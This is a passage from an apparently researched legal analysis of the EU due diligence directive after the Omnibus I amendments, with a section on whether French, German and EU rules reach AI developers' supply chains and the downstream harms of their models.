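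Critics of the cuts start from the UN standard, which applies to every business whatever its size. Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*, an analysis for two public-interest law organisations, warn that such narrow coverage could make the directive less effective against human rights abuses and environmental damage. Lawmakers answer that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money for the work. That is a fair reason to start with them, but a weaker one for leaving out a medium-sized company in a dangerous industry. Lawmakers partly conceded this in Omnibus I, which requires the Commission to consider by July 2031 whether to return to the old thresholds or add companies in high-risk sectors.

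Unlike some critics, the lawyers Schönfelder and Streibelt (2025) argue in *Only Half Thrown Under the Bus* that the directive's core due diligence duties remain strong. They regard the drop in the number of companies covered as the most serious loss.

### Damages after the removal of Article 29(1)

With Article 29(1) gone, whether a victim can claim damages depends on national law. The rest of Article 29 gives victims a right to full compensation "where a company is held liable pursuant to national law". According to a legal opinion excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, most lawyers take this to mean that states no longer have to introduce liability for due diligence failures. Others object that this would leave the rest of Article 29, and the directive's other references to civil liability, with nothing to refer to. To avoid this, they read the right to compensation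 as more than conditional.

The wording better supports the majority's view. The lawmakers deleted the one sentence that created the duty and explained that they wanted to leave the matter to the member states. The minority can point out that Article 1 still lists liability among the directive's subjects, and that the lawmakers insisted on victims' right to an effective remedy in the same explanation.

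Omnibus I removed two further rules that help foreign claimants. States no longer have to let unions and campaign groups bring claims on victims' behalf. They also no longer have to make their liability rules override foreign law, although they may. Without such an override, Yves Rocher could have relied on the two-year time limit that it said applied under Turkish law.

In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, the law professor Rühl (2026) argues that states should provide for civil liability even if the EU no longer obliges them to, because private lawsuits have advantages for enforcement. She adds that states should ensure that victims can pursue claims effectively in European courts. BAFA's recent history supports her argument, since a ministry can tell a regulator to stop checking reports and can lend its staff to other departments, but it cannot order a Turkish factory worker to withdraw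 a lawsuit. But the French cases show that lawsuits are slow and uncertain, which makes them a poor substitute for a regulator that does its job.

### Whether Germany may lower its own standard

In July 2026 the German coalition decided to copy the EU directive "one to one". The German rules would then apply only to companies with at least 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, about 150 companies according to the headline of van Rinsum (2026), *Reformpaket der Koalition*. In one respect those companies would have to do more than they do now, because the directive's duties extend beyond direct suppliers even without substantiated knowledge of a possible violation. Companies between the German and EU thresholds would no longer have a due diligence duty.

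Omnibus I added a second sentence to Article 1(2) of the directive, allowing states to adjust their existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to bring them into line with the directive. Without that sentence, the article might seem to forbid narrowing those laws, because it provides that the directive "shall not constitute grounds for reducing the level of protection" in existing national law.

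Omnibus I forbids states to depart from the EU rules on identifying risks, setting priorities, handling complaints and several other steps. That list does not include the thresholds that determine which companies are covered, so Taylor Wessing reads the directive too broadly when it says that national rules cannot be stricter than the EU minimum. Van den Berghe and colleagues recommend that states cover more companies than the directive requires. Germany therefore seems free under EU law to keep its threshold of 1,000 employees or to raise it.

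Schönfelder and Streibelt accept that the directive permits a smaller scope, but they see a possible obstacle in international law. Germany has ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which commits states to realise those rights step by step. Lawyers interpret this as also barring states from going backwards without good reason, and raising the threshold might breach that ban. The argument would succeed only if Germany owes this duty to workers abroad and reducing the burden on companies is not a good enough reason. Even then, a German court might not stop parliament from changing the law.

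The bill of September 2025 had its first reading on 16 January 2026. ZDFheute reported on 19 August that parliament had still not voted on it, and no vote had been reported by early December. The coalition had planned to transpose the directive in autumn 2026. On 10 November the environmental group Robin Wood was still asking its supporters to write to the justice ministry. According to Otten (2026) in *JETZT*, the ministry was making the important decisions on company liability.

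## How far the laws reach technology and AI companies

An AI company has a duty under one of these laws only if that law covers both the company and the harm. From July 2029, the EU directive will probably apply to the largest American AI developers, however many people they employ. It clearly covers how they obtain minerals, chips and labelled data. It may not cover what people do with the finished model, the source of most public concern about AI.

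### Which companies

The French law applies only to companies with their seat in France. It therefore does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Google's parent Alphabet, although a French subsidiary could qualify if it were large enough by itself. Mistral, a French AI developer, would be covered if it had 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide.

The German act applies to foreign companies with a branch in Germany only if they have at least 1,000 employees there. Johnston found that Google, with more than 2,500 employees in the country, and Microsoft, with about 3,000, meet this threshold, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

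*Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as amended, applies to a company formed outside the EU if its net turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion in two consecutive financial years. The test uses turnover from the year before the last financial year. For a company with calendar-year accounts, the first test in July 2029 will therefore probably use 2026 and 2027, so AI companies may already be earning the revenue that brings them under the directive.

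Suppose that OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year. At an illustrative exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the sum is:

- €1.5 billion × 1.15 = $1.725 billion
- $1.725 billion ÷ $50 billion = 3.45 percent

OpenAI would pass the threshold if about 3.4 percent of its revenue came from the EU. On revenue of $30 billion, the share would need to be just under 6 percent, and on the $10 billion annual rate that Johnston gives for June 2025, about 17 percent. Johnston noted that OpenAI does not publish a regional breakdown, but at the two higher revenue figures it would be surprising if the EU, one of the world's largest markets, accounted for less than the required share.

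Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it faces the same test. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The EU threshold is about 5 percent of that nine-month total. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news report on the listing documents. If that share held in 2026, Anthropic would reach the threshold with roughly 16 percent of its non-American sales in the EU. This is only an estimate, because the reported split does not separate the EU from other foreign markets.

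Distribution partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales. The directive measures a foreign company's turnover by that company's own accounting rules, and it is unclear whether a sale by Amazon to a German customer would count as Anthropic's turnover in the EU.

| Company | French law | German act | EU directive from July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Microsoft | No, unless a French subsidiary is large enough | Yes | Yes; Alphabet earned $102 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024 |
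| OpenAI | No | No | Likely |
| Anthropic | No | No | Likely |
| Mistral | Only with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Only with 1,000 employees in Germany | Only with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |

Mistral's last entry shows an oddity in the directive. European companies have to exceed both an employee threshold and a turnover threshold, while foreign companies only have to exceed a turnover threshold. A European laboratory with 4,000 employees and €3 billion in sales would have no duty, but an American one with the same number of employees and €1.6 billion in EU sales would. The difference has some logic, since a foreign company's link to the European market is its sales there rather than the size of its workforce at home, but the two laboratories' models could carry the same risks.

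Such high thresholds also exclude small companies with dangerous products. During the negotiations, Privacy International and more than 75 other organisations warned that the directive would miss many providers of surveillance and facial recognition software. Trøen (2024), in *Sustainability Check*, describes a police department that used a technology company's AI to monitor 600,000 social media users to try to predict who would commit crimes. The system wrongly linked tweets about Islam with potential extremism.

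By 2024, according to Trøen, negotiators had removed almost 70 percent of the companies covered by the original proposal. Omnibus I then removed about 70 percent of the rest. If the two counts are comparable, roughly a tenth of the companies originally covered remain.

A developer below the thresholds may still get questions from customers above them. Johnston gives the example of Allianz, a German insurer whose employees use a customised ChatGPT in their daily work. If a court found the tool "necessary" for Allianz's services, OpenAI would be part of the insurer's supply chain under the German act. A large customer of Mistral might have to examine Mistral in the same way. An insurer is unlikely to put its chatbot supplier near the top of its risk analysis, though, and Omnibus I restricts what the insurer can ask of a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees.

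### Upstream: minerals, chips and data labelling

The directive requires due diligence on a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". The upstream part of that chain covers business partners' activities "related to the production of goods or the provision of services by that company". The definition expressly includes extracting raw materials, manufacturing parts and developing the product or service.

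The word "services" matters because many AI companies sell only services. Johnston contrasts the directive with California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act, which requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose their efforts against slavery and trafficking, but only for "tangible goods offered for sale". The act therefore doesn't cover a company that sells only access to a model. US federal bans on imports made with forced labour also cover only goods, and the country has no general due diligence law.

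Johnston thinks that if OpenAI rents a data centre from Microsoft, it should presumably look into the labour behind the chips inside. The directive's text supports this, because its definition of an "indirect business partner" includes any entity that performs operations related to the company's products or services, even without a contract between the two. The chip manufacturer and the mine that supplies it would both qualify. Microsoft would have its own duty regarding the same chips, so each company might be tempted to leave the investigation to the other.

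Either could still miss abuses, because Omnibus I lets a company start from what is already known. Reports about abuse in mining and about the Kenyan labellers are easy to find, but an obscure labelling subcontractor could go unnoticed.

Norway's Transparency Act deals with this partly by letting anyone write to a company and ask how it handles such risks. The Act applies to foreign companies only if they are liable to tax in Norway. Johnston found that Google and Microsoft met this condition but that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no permanent establishment there, did not.

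The French law can reach this kind of work through the contractor. In July 2019 Sherpa and UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, sent a formal notice to Teleperformance over workers' rights in its operations abroad. Teleperformance is a French outsourcing group that runs call centres and moderates online content for other companies. This work needs many employees, so a contractor can exceed the law's employee threshold even when the AI company that hires it does not.

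It is less clear whether the directive covers damage from data centres. It defines environmental harm using a list of prohibitions and obligations, many of them from international conventions. Van den Berghe and colleagues warn that this definition is so complex that companies could interpret it differently, and they want member states to clarify that it includes climate-related damage. Johnston counts the carbon emissions from training a model among the upstream harms of AI, but without that clarification a company could argue that it does not have to address them.

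Johnston also checked what AI companies had published about their suppliers and concluded that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to comply fully with their pending obligations under the directive. OpenAI had a supplier code of conduct but did not report how it monitored suppliers or how many incidents it had dealt with. Anthropic had no readily apparent supplier code, and its public commitments concerned harm from the use of AI. Microsoft and Google published annual supply chain reports, and Microsoft compared its practices with the German and Norwegian laws.

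Omnibus I has made part of this analysis out of date. Johnston used the old threshold of €450 million and expected national authorities to be in place by July 2026. No company now has to comply before July 2029, so none has yet broken the directive's rules, and Johnston's finding is evidence only of poor preparation.

BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, sees a similar pattern across the technology sector. Companies that have worked on human rights for years have generally focused on the effects of their products and paid less attention to their full value chains. They have therefore done most of their work on the harms that the directive covers least clearly.

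### Downstream: what people do with the model

The downstream half of the definition is much narrower. It covers partners' activities "related to the distribution, transport and storage of a product of that company", and only if the partner carries them out "for the company or on behalf of the company". Van den Berghe and colleagues conclude that this leaves important gaps in covering harm from the use, sale and disposal of products. On this reading, a developer would have to consider the working conditions of a firm that ships its devices, but could ignore what buyers do with the devices.

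BSR reads the directive more broadly. It argues that a product's harmful effects are in scope if they are connected to the company's own operations, which the directive covers separately from the chain of activities. Its examples include how developers design an AI system to deal with bias, and the sale of surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution. BSR wrote before the EU adopted Omnibus I, but the amendment left the definition of the chain of activities unchanged.

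The directive's text partly supports BSR, because its definition of stakeholders includes people whose rights could be "directly affected by the products, services and operations of the company". Lawmakers narrowed the definition in 2026 by adding the word "directly", but they kept the reference to products and services. But if every effect of a product counted as part of the company's own operations, lawmakers would have had little reason to limit the downstream half of the chain of activities so carefully. A possible middle position is that the company is responsible for its own decisions about design and sale but has no duty to monitor everything its customers do.

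If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm, the downstream half of the directive's chain of activities does not apply, because the user is not distributing anything for the developer. But the developer trained the model, chose its safeguards and operates the service that produced the reply, so the harm is about as close to the company's own operations as a product harm can get. The claim would still need to involve a human right that the directive protects. If that right is not on the main list, the company must have been able to foresee the risk, which would be hard to deny after similar incidents.

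A model sold to a police force for surveillance is a harder case. The force is a business partner because it has a contract with the developer, but surveillance is not distribution, transport or storage. BSR would focus on the developer's decision to sell. That argument is persuasive if the developer knew about the force's record of abuse or adapted the model for the force, but weaker if the police bought a general-purpose model and later found their own use for it. The distribution of products subject to export controls also no longer counts as part of the chain of activities once the authorities approve the export.

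A developer might also offer its model only as an online service, partly through another company's cloud. The upstream half of the definition mentions products and services, but the downstream half mentions only "a product". A court could infer that lawmakers meant to leave out downstream services, so a cloud company that resells the model would not count as a distributor. This would matter less because the company's data centres are already covered upstream, since the developer needs them to provide the service. Online delivery also strengthens BSR's argument because the developer, unlike a company that has sold a camera, keeps control of its product and can look for misuse and cut off a customer.

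In its TotalEnergies ruling, the Paris court included customers' emissions because they result from the company's own decision to extract and sell oil. The EU directive uses similar wording, requiring companies to identify harm "arising from their own operations". By analogy, a lawyer could argue that a developer that releases a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can be almost certain that it will harm some of them, even if nobody can predict whom.

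The analogy is weak, however, because EU lawmakers considered downstream activities and chose to list only three, while the French law does not mention customers. Most conversations with a chatbot also harm nobody, whereas burning oil always releases carbon dioxide. TotalEnergies has appealed, and a French judgment on French law does not bind courts interpreting the directive. The analogy works best for a product with essentially one use, such as software built to track dissidents.

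The European Commission must publish its main guidelines on the directive by 26 July 2027. They could settle some of this in practice, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

### Whether other EU laws already cover use

Campaigners wanted the directive to explicitly cover how customers use a company's products. In a letter to the negotiators, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) argued that many of the technology sector's most severe risks lie downstream. Its main example was spyware, whose potential targets included at least 14 world leaders. Spyware companies had little obligation to check whether repeat customers were using their products legitimately, and a duty covering use would give them a reason to check. The Centre also pointed out that technology companies keep updating their products for years after a sale, so their relationship with the customer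 continues.

The usual reply is that the EU already regulates use through two other laws. The AI Act bans some AI practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries and requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services pose to society. Rules written for a particular technology can be clearer than a general duty to respect human rights. A developer with millions of customers also cannot investigate each of them.

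The AI Act and the Digital Services Act offer limited help to someone who has already suffered harm. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a regulator. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Neither article provides damages. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act allows users to seek compensation for losses caused by a provider's breach, but chatbot users can rely on it only if the chatbot counts as an intermediary service.

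The distressed chatbot user may do better under the EU's new rules on defective products, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, according to Poland Insight's *EU Product Liability Rules Overhauled*. The rules treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological injury. They would not help someone the police wrongly put under surveillance, because neither discrimination nor a breach of privacy is by itself grounds for a claim.

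People outside the EU have the least protection. The AI Act mainly concerns systems sold or used in the EU, so it would do little for a dissident abroad whose government bought a European company's surveillance model. The directive applies to harm anywhere in the world, which is the strongest reason to want it to cover how customers use a company's products. Since the campaigners wrote their letter, however, Omnibus I has removed the common EU right to damages. The dissident could still use the company's complaints procedure or alert a regulator, but could claim damages only if national law allowed it.
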